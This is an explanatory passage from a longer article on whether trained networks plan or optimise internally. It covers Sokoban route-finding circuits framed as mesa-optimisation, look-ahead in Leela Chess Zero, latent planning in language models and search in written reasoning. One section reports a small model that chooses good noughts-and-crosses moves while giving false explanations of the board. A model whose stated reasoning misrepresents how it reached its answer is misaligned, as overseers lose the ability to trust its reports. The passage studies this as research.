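2. Extending: other kernels lengthen each route by one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Some continue in a straight line and others pass the route to a channel for a different direction, which makes a turn.
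3. Pruning: walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The extension kernels carry these back along the route and cancel its last few moves.
4. Settling: channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so the strongest one wins. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

The kernels for straight lines have larger weights than those for turns, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. In one large test level, this tendency led the route growing backwards from the target to continue straight up at a junction, then turn and run into a wall. Negative activation from the wall spread back along this dead end until the other branch replaced it and joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the wall's activation positive instead, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

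They repeated this change in 512 levels, at moments when part of a route was about to collapse next to a negative activation. The change saved the route in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative activations also have other functions.

The extension kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so the network has learned part of a model of the game, although it wasn't given one in training. The mechanism appeared early, with the winner-takes-all connections in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four more networks that started from different random weights developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most had clear winner-takes-all connections.

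### Two routes to the same target

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right or by going right and then down. At first, the path channels showed both routes, with similar activations for "down" and "right" on the box's square. Within a couple of steps, the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active, so the network uses these connections to choose between the routes.

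A simplified rule shows how a tiny lead can decide the matter. Let "down" start at 0.51 and "right" at 0.49, and in each round let each activation change by half its lead over the other:

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

In the sixth round, "right" falls below zero. If "down" and "right" had both started at exactly 0.50, this rule would never have chosen between them. The real network breaks the tie because its connections make "down" reinforce itself more strongly than "right" does. This bias does not depend on which route is better, much as the courier's search program took path B only because B came first in its list.

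When routes differ in length, the shorter one usually connects the box to the target first, because routes grow by a few squares each time the network runs. It then suppresses the others. A planner that scored routes by their reward would deduct more from longer ones, since each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, but the path channels contain no such deduction.

The researchers tested this explanation by setting the activations so that the network began with two unfinished routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each lacking its last two squares. The network chose the longer route, which reached the target with a higher activation, although its six extra pushes reduced the score by 0.6 points. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network chose the shorter one.

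These starting states were artificial, and in ordinary levels the network usually finds short routes. "It minimises the number of steps" therefore summarises its usual choices well, but is inaccurate when the shortest route is not the first to connect.

The mechanism also explains a failure on larger boards. Activations fade as a route gets longer, and the network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. On enlarged versions of a zig-zag level, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 and failed beyond that. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. Neither limit could have been predicted just from knowing that the network tries to put boxes on targets.

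### Is the Sokoban network a learned optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the game-playing network they studied is a mesa-optimiser, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense of a network that searches internally with an explicit objective. In their view, the activations in the path channels resemble a learned value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network keeps the route with the highest activations.

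The evidence for internal search is strong and goes further than the earlier study's. The network builds alternative routes, abandons those that hit obstacles and selects one of the rest. The researchers could disrupt the pruning and the selection separately.

It is less clear that the network represents an objective. A route's activation seems mainly to reflect whether the route is still open. It does not estimate the reward the route will bring, since it ignores the penalty for each step and partly depends on how straight the route is and which direction it takes. The network has a separate output that estimates future reward, and the researchers think it probably counts the squares on the planned routes. But the network computes that estimate from the finished plan and does not use it to choose between routes.

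Whether the network qualifies therefore depends on what counts as an explicit objective. It qualifies if a signal that rises at targets, falls at obstacles and decides between routes is enough. The case is weak if the same search must also be able to run with a different objective, because the aim of joining boxes to targets is built into the kernels that start and extend the routes. The network is closer to a specialised route-finder than to a general optimiser with Sokoban as its goal.

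The account also doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, only how routes for a single box compete. Slight changes to an obstacle's shape sometimes change the chosen plan for no apparent reason, and the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero is much larger, with 109 million weights in 15 layers, and it chooses each move in a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without its usual tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of the network did not, to exclude positions that simple rules can handle. In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook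 gives checkmate on h4.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and patched in activations from the altered one, one square and one layer at a time. If this made the right move much less probable, the original activations on that square had contained information necessary for choosing it.

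The square where White's next move would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's landing square and the altered square. This reduced the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

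They also found a route by which this information reaches the first move. Attention heads pass information between squares, and one head often carried it from the landing square of White's second move to the landing square of the first. Setting that single connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could identify White's second move with 92% accuracy.

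This is good evidence that Leela uses look-ahead in these puzzles, but Jenner explains in a post about the work, also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, that it is not evidence of search. The experiments examined positions with one clearly best line and did not show that the network compares that line with others. A network could follow a single promising line and fall back on a safe move if the line looked bad. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but has only anecdotal evidence. Jenner also considers it unlikely that Leela contains a general search procedure with a replaceable objective.

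### The case for stored patterns

A critic commenting on Jenner's post disputed even the claim of look-ahead. The critic suggested that Leela may have learned the knight sacrifice as one large pattern, with Black's king on h8, its escape square covered and a rook ready to reach the edge of the board. Leela would have learned the exceptions too, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the rook. Such a pattern also depends on h4, so patching h4 would disrupt it just as it would disrupt a calculation.

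Unfamiliar positions can help distinguish the two explanations, because a network that calculates can combine familiar moves in new ways, while one that stores patterns needs to have seen something similar. The critic suggested removing one tactic from the examples that teach a network to recognise forced mates, but leaving it in the examples that teach it to choose moves. A network that calculates could still recognise mates that use the tactic by following the moves it would choose through to checkmate.

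Jenner replied that stored patterns and general calculation lie at opposite ends of a continuum, with Leela probably somewhere in between. Some of the network's parts work across many positions. Jenner and colleagues found 22 attention heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. The critic accepted that such general parts exist but thought they served to recognise patterns.

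The critic also tested Leela's network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with a single winning move. The network found the right first move in slightly more than half of them, and it did no worse on longer mates than on shorter ones. White could force a win in every problem, so a player who had seen the mate would have been almost certain of winning. The network's value function gave White an average winning chance of only about 40% in the problems it solved and about 30% in those it missed.

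This is a fair objection to the idea that Leela solves hard problems by calculating them to the end. It is weaker evidence against the network looking a few moves ahead in the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected. The composed problems are unlike ordinary games, so the network may often have found a natural-looking first move by luck. The critic also accepted that a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would fit the results.

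### Right moves that the network abandons

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues computed the move Leela's policy would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. Using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles in which the policy would have chosen the right move after some intermediate layer but did not choose it in the final output. They also required Leela to find the rest of the solution once the right first move had been played.

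Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Patching the square where the player's second move lands had a large effect, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. A probe identified the second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of cases, the network still preferred the right move after its last attention step, so the switch to a wrong move came only in the last layer's final calculation.

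Most of the abandoned solutions looked risky. A sacrifice occurred in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers found that the later layers give more weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this caution led the network to abandon correct solutions, they found the direction in the activations that made the policy give more weight to threats, and steered the second-to-last layer the opposite way. Leela then solved 71.7% of the puzzles whose solutions it had abandoned.

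On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it did more than release solutions the network had already found. It may therefore make the network sacrifice more often in general, which helps with puzzles because the answer is often a sacrifice. The steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original network had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved. The last layer also improves ordinary play, since a policy read from the second-last layer had an Elo rating almost 600 points below the full network's.

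As the earlier comparison with full search showed, Leela's own value function nearly always rated the right move in these puzzles above the one the policy chose. The network therefore does not always output the move its value function rates highest. This can happen because the policy chooses in one pass over the current position, before those ratings exist. To get the ratings, the researchers made each move and ran the network again on the new position. The policy was also trained to imitate the results of a search rather than to maximise the network's own value estimates.

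"It picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning" is thus a poor description of Leela's policy network in these positions. It fits the complete engine better, because the tree search evaluates the positions that follow each move. But the engine needs more simulations to recover the abandoned solutions than it would if its policy were read from the second-last layer.

### Choosing between several targets

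Some games require a network to choose what to pursue as well as how to reach it. In a maze game where the only target was a piece of cheese, researchers found channels that tracked the cheese, and they could redirect the network by changing those channels. A later experiment used Heist, a game with up to three keys and a gem. The player must collect the blue, green and red keys in that order to open the locks in front of the gem.

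If the network worked out the best available target, it should choose differently when there are no locks. The test was a cross-shaped maze without locks, where each arm held one key or the gem. The network could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time.

The network used the same channels for all four targets, with different activations for each, and the average activation rose whenever the network collected something. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the network collect the green key first 94% of the time. The change may have made the start of the level resemble a later stage, when the blue key would already be gone. But subtracting 5.8 made it collect the red key first 52% of the time, which does not follow from this explanation.

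The network's behaviour depended on where the activations were as well as how strong they were. Setting the activations to zero in one arm of the maze made the network avoid that arm, whichever target it contained. Its choice seems to depend more on learned signals about the stage of the level and where to go next than on comparing what each target is worth. These results come mostly from one saved version of a small network, and some of the changes pushed activations outside their normal range.

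### How far the results carry

The Sokoban experiments show that training on rewards alone can produce a network that plans internally, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. A DRC matches its activations to the squares of the board, which makes a spatial plan easy for the network to build and for researchers to read. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other designs may learn different procedures. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network of another design that also plays Sokoban, and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network in a generic environment would learn to plan.

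Chess favours look-ahead more than many other tasks do, and even in chess the evidence covers a narrow range of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept 2.5% of the puzzles in a collection that already consisted of tactical positions. In a comment below the post, Jenner says that the same mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

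The methods may also be harder to apply to other tasks. A chess researcher knows the rules and can use a stronger engine to find the best line, so they know which future moves a probe should look for. In a less orderly task, researchers may have no example where they know for certain why the system acted as it did. Even in chess, Jenner could not tell from the look-ahead results whether Leela is trying to win or is pursuing something else that usually goes along with winning.

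## How do language models choose their words and reasoning steps?

A language model makes far more choices than a chess program. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred tokens, and the model picks each one from a vocabulary that often contains more than 100,000. The network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text.

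The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose the courier uses a language model to write notes for customers. The model starts a note with "Parcel" 60% of the time and "Delivered" 40% of the time. After "Parcel", it has four equally likely ways to finish. After "Delivered", it writes "to the shed" 90% of the time. Each note that starts with "Parcel" therefore has a probability of 15%, while "Delivered to the shed" has a probability of 36%. Always taking the most probable next word and ordinary sampling both choose words without comparing whole notes. The first method starts with "Parcel" and misses the most probable note, while the second produces that note 36% of the time.

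### The most probable text may be empty

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested what happens when a program does find the most probable text, using neural networks that translate English into German. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token texts than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can list them all. But each added token makes a text less probable, so once an unfinished translation is less probable than some complete one, a search can discard it and all its continuations. This shortcut let them find the most probable translation of all 2,169 sentences in a test set.

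Translation programs normally use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable unfinished translations, extends each by one token, and again keeps only the most probable. The table compares beam search with exact search and with always taking the most probable next token. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
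|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, keeping 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% probability to stopping immediately and 70% to each of the 20 tokens in a good translation. The good translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, so the empty one is more probable. A program that samples from this model would still write something 99.9% of the time. The empty translation was the most probable more often for longer sentences, and nearly always for those of more than 40 tokens.

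Stahlberg and Byrne regard this as an error in the model, which gives too much probability to short translations. Forbidding very short outputs did not solve the problem, because exact search then tended to return translations only slightly longer than the minimum. When they required each translation to be as long as the human one, exact search scored 37.9 on part of the test set, compared with 37.0 for beam search. Probability was therefore a reasonable guide to quality among translations of the right length.

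*Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) points out that a weak search can hide large flaws in a model, so researchers need to measure search errors and model errors separately. Because the single most probable output reveals little about the rest of a model's probabilities, the study uses exact search to find a set of top-ranked translations and also uses random samples.

A better search for probable text made the translations much worse. It would have improved them if probable text were the goal of these models and weak search the only obstacle. The probabilities describe a policy, which people use by sampling from it or running a limited search, rather than a score that the model tries to maximise over whole texts.

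These were translation models trained to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more probable, so a current chatbot's most probable answer may well be a good one. But the sampling program still draws one token at a time, without searching for the most probable answer.

### Choosing a word before writing it

A model that writes one token at a time can still prepare for later ones, because the network may compute more than the next token requires. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for calling this latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that

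1. causes the model to write that word or concept later (forward planning), and
2. causes the model to write preceding words that lead up to it (backward planning).

The conditions require more than a probe that can predict a later word. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict several numbers ahead, although the task requires no planning. The second condition also excludes some representations that affect later words. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation probably has no role in producing "is".

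*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example of latent planning, an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line described a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of that first line. The model normally ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended the line with "a powerful habit". Suppression changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, so the example meets both conditions.

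The two active words suggest that the model was considering alternatives. But suppressing one of them does not show how the model chose between them, or whether it compared the lines they would lead to.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested planning over a much shorter span. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". It can choose the right article reliably only if it has some representation of the noun.

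In a test of five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights, all five usually wrote "a" when it was correct. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was correct, doing so more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". A similar test with "is" and "are" suggests that the smaller models could work out the later word but did not use it to choose the earlier one. They could work out how many dogs were left after some had gone, but they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

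The researchers trained extra networks to break the models' activations into features, each of which tends to respond to a single concept. They found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Setting these features to zero made models less likely to write "an" where they had previously used it correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had chosen the wrong article, but multiplying random features did not. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which models are more likely to write anyway.

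The "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" partly through other features, including some that respond to the need for a particular article. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the feature while holding all the others fixed, the effect was much weaker, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that it acts only directly. Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit that happens to take two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where they found similar planning features.

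The results for rhyming couplets were weaker. The largest model completed about 60% of couplets with a full rhyme, but it showed little sign of a plan when it started most second lines. Features that detect the approaching end of a line then directed the model's attention back to the first line, where it retrieved the sound it had to match.

The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered line, and had the model finish each one with the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with both, so the altered wording did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original wording did.

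The largest models sometimes planned a short phrase instead of just the final word. For example, a feature for "night" could lead a model to write "in the night". Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

Nainani and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to complete the carrot couplet, and it produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no sign that it had chosen "habit" in advance. Features for the sound and for the idea of compulsion combined only when the model reached the last word.

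Gemma-2-2B did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its program failed the test. The model switched between planning and improvising within a single program, so classifying the whole model as a planner or a non-planner would be misleading.

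Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training gives models little incentive to plan. The model learns to predict each next word of a text that somebody else has written. If the text contains "an accountant", a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" may give "an" a low probability, but it still receives "an" from the text before predicting the next word. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, so it may face more pressure to plan.

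### Plans that a probe can find but the model does not use

A language model's size alone does not determine how far ahead it plans. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied couplets written by 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They first trained probes to predict the second rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest model of each family, those activations contained clear information about the rhyme.

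This information could be a by-product of the network's attention to the previous word. To find out whether the models used it, Ma and Rui ran each model on pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from one run into the other, either at the last word or at the line break, and checked whether the new second line rhymed with the copied word. With activations from all layers copied at once, this happened in the following share of trials:

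| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

When producing a rhyme, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B used the last word of the first line. They also had information about the rhyme at the line break but apparently did not rely on it. Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B depended on the line break. Around layer 30 of 62, a few of its attention heads transferred information about the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Copying the outputs of five heads reproduced about 90% of the effect of copying everything in the best single layer.

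The percentages are rough because the study used only five pairs of first lines, although a second method with much more data gave the same pattern in the three largest models. The study also measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the earlier words in the line prepared for it. The results are therefore evidence for Hanna and Ameisen's first condition but not their second, even for Gemma-3-27B.

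### Revising an answer before writing it

Some experimental models come closer to internal search. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it writes anything. On multiple-choice questions, the model first spread its probability across the answers, then converged on one. In 32% of cases it later backtracked, switching to another answer. The first choice was usually the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and backtracking improved accuracy by 34%.

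The difficulty of the choice affected how long exploration took. Replacing plausible wrong answers with unrelated ones made it 54% shorter. When no correct answer was available, the model never settled on an answer. This fits a process that weighs candidates against one another, but the question supplied the candidates, so the study gives no evidence that the model can generate its own and search through them.

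### How written reasoning resembles search

Most reasoning models extend their computation without such a loop, by writing text that the network can read on later passes. The model can record an intermediate result and use it hundreds of tokens later. It can also propose an approach, check the result and try something else.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) distinguishes linear reasoning, which goes straight from one step to the next, from backtracking reasoning, in which a model returns to earlier steps. Backtracking often starts with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". These are ordinary tokens that the model writes because they are probable at that point. Once it has written "wait", a correction becomes more likely than another step in the same direction.

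Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's habit of checking its work without rewarding the checks directly. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a problem. Four include a check, and three of those are correct. Of the six without a check, two are correct. With GRPO, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1, since half of the answers are correct. The answers with a check have a combined advantage of 3 − 1 = +2, and those without have 2 − 4 = −2, so training tends to make checking more likely.

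GRPO credits every token in an answer equally, so it also reinforces any pointless checks in a correct answer. This may be one reason models sometimes reason more than they need to. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that models similar to OpenAI's o1 often work through several solutions to easy mathematics problems.

Models can also fail to check their work when checking would help. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, models tended to backtrack on factual questions, where it made their answers worse, but not on arithmetic with altered rules, where it would have helped. The study attributes the choice of reasoning style to weak signals and finds that changing the first tokens of the response can influence that choice.

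### How systematic is the search?

A tree-search program can return exactly to any earlier unfinished solution, which *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an explicit part of the method. A reasoning model's only record of earlier attempts is the text it has written, so to avoid repeating an attempt, it has to find the earlier one among thousands of tokens and recognise that the two are the same. *TSLM* (2026) argues that ordinary reasoning models commit to a single path, and trains models to write out whole trees, including failed branches.

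*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) tests how well models search in text. It defines an exploration as systematic if every step is possible under the rules of the problem, the exploration reaches a solution, and every step helps either to find a solution or to rule out an alternative.

They use a simple formula to explain why a model that sometimes overlooks a branch can do well on small problems and badly on large ones. If a problem requires d two-way decisions and has m solutions, the probability of finding at least one is

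P(success) = 1 − (1 − qᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

where q measures how reliably the model explores both branches. With q at 0.9, the formula gives these results:

| Decisions d | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 40 | 2% | 15% |

With ten solutions, the model looks almost perfect up to ten decisions, so a test that stopped there would not reveal the weakness. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the solutions are independent. Solutions that share early branches can be lost together, which makes success less likely than the table suggests.

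Lu and colleagues measured the weakness directly by asking six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. The models included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. A simple program can do this task without missing or repeating any orderings. All six models found a smaller share of the orderings as the total grew, and the share fell sooner for the smaller models.

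The written reasoning shows some of the causes. In one puzzle, the models had to combine 12, 13, 2 and 8 to make 24. One model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 several times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another alternated between the same few attempts 90 times until it ran out of tokens. In other tasks, models returned to the wrong point after a dead end, kept using outdated information, or stopped before covering all the possibilities.

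Written reasoning can still be search despite these failures. In the number puzzle, the models generated candidates, calculated their values and stopped at the first that equalled 24, which is a generate-and-test search. Lu and colleagues' third condition is stricter than search requires, since a program that repeats some work is still searching. Their results show that the models searched unreliably, so a model's failure to find an option is weak evidence that none exists.

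The models in this test date from early 2025. Current models can complete much longer tasks and may stay reliable on larger problems, but we can't tell from this test how much larger. We can't tell from the ModeBench results for 2026 models either, because they measure how varied separate answers are, not how thoroughly a model explores the options within one answer. A model that can run code can also write a short program to list the orderings, and the program then does the systematic search.

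### Good moves with bad explanations

Even when a model's reasoning looks like a search, its action may not depend on that reasoning in the way the text suggests. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined this with noughts and crosses, a game small enough for a program to calculate the best moves in every position. They used GRPO to train small language models to write reasoning and then choose a move. The rewards depended on the format and on whether the move was legal and among the best available, but not on whether the reasoning was true.

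The strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from choosing the best move 8% of the time to about 76%. Memorising individual positions does not explain the improvement, because the model did almost as well on positions outside the training data. It also played complete games without making an illegal move, but its explanations could be badly wrong.

In one position, the model was playing X:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
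|---|---|---|---|
| Top | empty | O | X |
| Centre | X | empty | X |
| Bottom | O | empty | O |

The model chose the middle square, which was the best move because it wins at once by completing the centre row. But the stated reason was a win on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which is impossible because O already holds the bottom right corner.

Nagar and Tan give two more examples of good moves with false descriptions of the board, but these are less telling. In the first, the model wrote that its move would force a win, but X already threatened to win in two places. O would lose whatever it did, so every legal move counted as a best move. In the second, the model claimed there were two Os and one empty square, when there were one O and six empty squares. Any of the four corners would have held the draw, so a random legal move had a two-in-three chance of being right.

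The errors could also affect play. In another position, the model wrote that the board was full when some squares were still empty, and then failed to block a winning move by X.

These are individual examples from a model with 1.5 billion weights. Nagar and Tan do not report how often its explanations disagreed with the board, so the examples show that such disagreement can happen but not how common it is in small models, let alone frontier ones.

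Nagar and Tan also looked for signs of strategy inside the model. Probes identified whose turn it was and the stage of the game perfectly, both before and after training. The probes were much less accurate at identifying the strategic situation, such as whether a player had to block, and training did not change this. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to use information in the prompt better and did not develop new strategic concepts. However, they measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its reasoning, so they would have missed any representation that formed during writing.

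Another experiment copied activations between pairs of similar positions with different best moves. Copying them at layer 25 of 28, at the point where the model gives its answer, made it choose the other position's best move in 66 of 100 pairs. The same change at three earlier layers had no effect. This suggests that the model settles on its move late in the network. But a change so close to the output may copy a finished decision, so it reveals little about how the model reached that decision.

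### When does the text explain the choice?

A model that chooses the right square but describes the board wrongly still gets full reward for the move, so training reinforces the false description along with the move. Training would discourage the false description only if it tended to lead to worse moves.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, when a model reasons soundly but gives an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning. Lu and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly works out that x = 5 and then answers 7. A model's summary of its reasoning can also be incomplete. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after trying many combinations in the number puzzle, could recall only a few when asked to summarise its attempts.

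Written reasoning is probably a better guide to how a model reaches its answer when the task is too long for the network to complete in a single pass. To multiply two large numbers, a model may need to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps, so an error in the text is likely to carry through to the answer. In noughts and crosses, the network can choose a move directly from the board in the prompt, so a false description written before the move need not affect it.

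Researchers can test how much a model's choice depends on its written explanation by editing the explanation and having the model choose again. They could replace the false diagonal with the correct row, or with another false claim. If the move changes to match the edited text, the model was using the explanation, whether or not it was true. The explanation had little effect on the choice if the move stays the same after every edit.

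## How well does the optimiser model predict what AI systems do?

"The courier minimises delivery time" can mean that the robot's program compares delivery times, or only that people can predict the robot's routes correctly by assuming it has that goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. An observer treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do what makes sense given them. One of his examples is a chess computer, which an opponent can predict better by looking for good moves than by tracing its circuits.

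To show that a system computes by optimising, researchers have to find a process inside it that compares options, as they came close to doing with the Sokoban network. They can show that a system behaves as if it optimised without examining its internals, but they have to state an objective in advance and test whether that objective predicts the system's choices in new situations better than a simpler description does.

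Testing the optimiser model requires new situations, because any behaviour maximises some objective, as the bottle cap's does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that even a policy that acts at random may fit some combination of beliefs and a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes.

The fence across the courier's usual route was a new situation of this kind, and psychologists have applied the same logic to animals. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 1948 in which rats that had learned a maze took shortcuts they had never walked, which a memorised series of turns can't explain. A comment on the post *Clarifying the agent like structure problem* applies the logic to software. A computer that steers events through a single exploit can no longer do so once someone patches that exploit,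 but a system that can plan could find another.

### Competence at many goals requires a model of the world

A system that chooses actions by their results needs some way to predict those results. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, however its developers built or trained it. They define a world model as an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability of each possible next state.

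The agent in the theorem receives a goal along with the current state. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. A maximum failure rate δ of 10% means that the agent achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best possible policy would. The proof also assumes that the world has a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and no dead ends, and that the agent can see the complete state.

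The proof extracts the probabilities from the agent's choices between incompatible sub-goals. Suppose a sticky gate opens on 70% of the courier robot's pushes. A researcher asks the robot to turn left or right and then push the gate ten times. If it turns left, it succeeds when the gate opens at most k times, and if it turns right, it succeeds when the gate opens more than k times. When k is 6, turning right succeeds 65% of the time. When k is 7, it succeeds only 38% of the time, so turning left is better. A competent robot therefore switches from right to left when k rises from 6 to 7, and the researcher can infer from this that the gate opens on roughly 70% of pushes without watching the gate.

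If the true probability of a transition is P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 | 0% | 10 percentage points |
| 50% | 51 | 50% | 14 percentage points |
| 50% | 5,001 | 50% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 1% | 51 | 0% | 2 percentage points |

An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can handle very long goals. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability, so the agent need not have learned how likely the rare event is. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results needs no world model.

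They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agent mastered longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that real agents are competent only in some areas, so a single transition the agent handles badly can ruin a worst-case guarantee even if that transition hardly ever matters. The experiment partly answers this objection, but only for a tiny world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the agent sees everything, and also covers less general agents. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, allow hidden states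 if the researcher can restart the environment.

The theorem concerns the information a policy contains and doesn't establish how the agent uses it. An enormous table listing the right action for every state and goal would contain the same information, but looking up an entry involves no planning. Richens and colleagues state this limitation. Their result therefore removes one objection to the optimiser model, that a system trained without a model of the world lacks the knowledge it needs to optimise, but it doesn't show that the system compares possible futures.

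### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a single utility function behind the choices that language models state. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then fitted a formula in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

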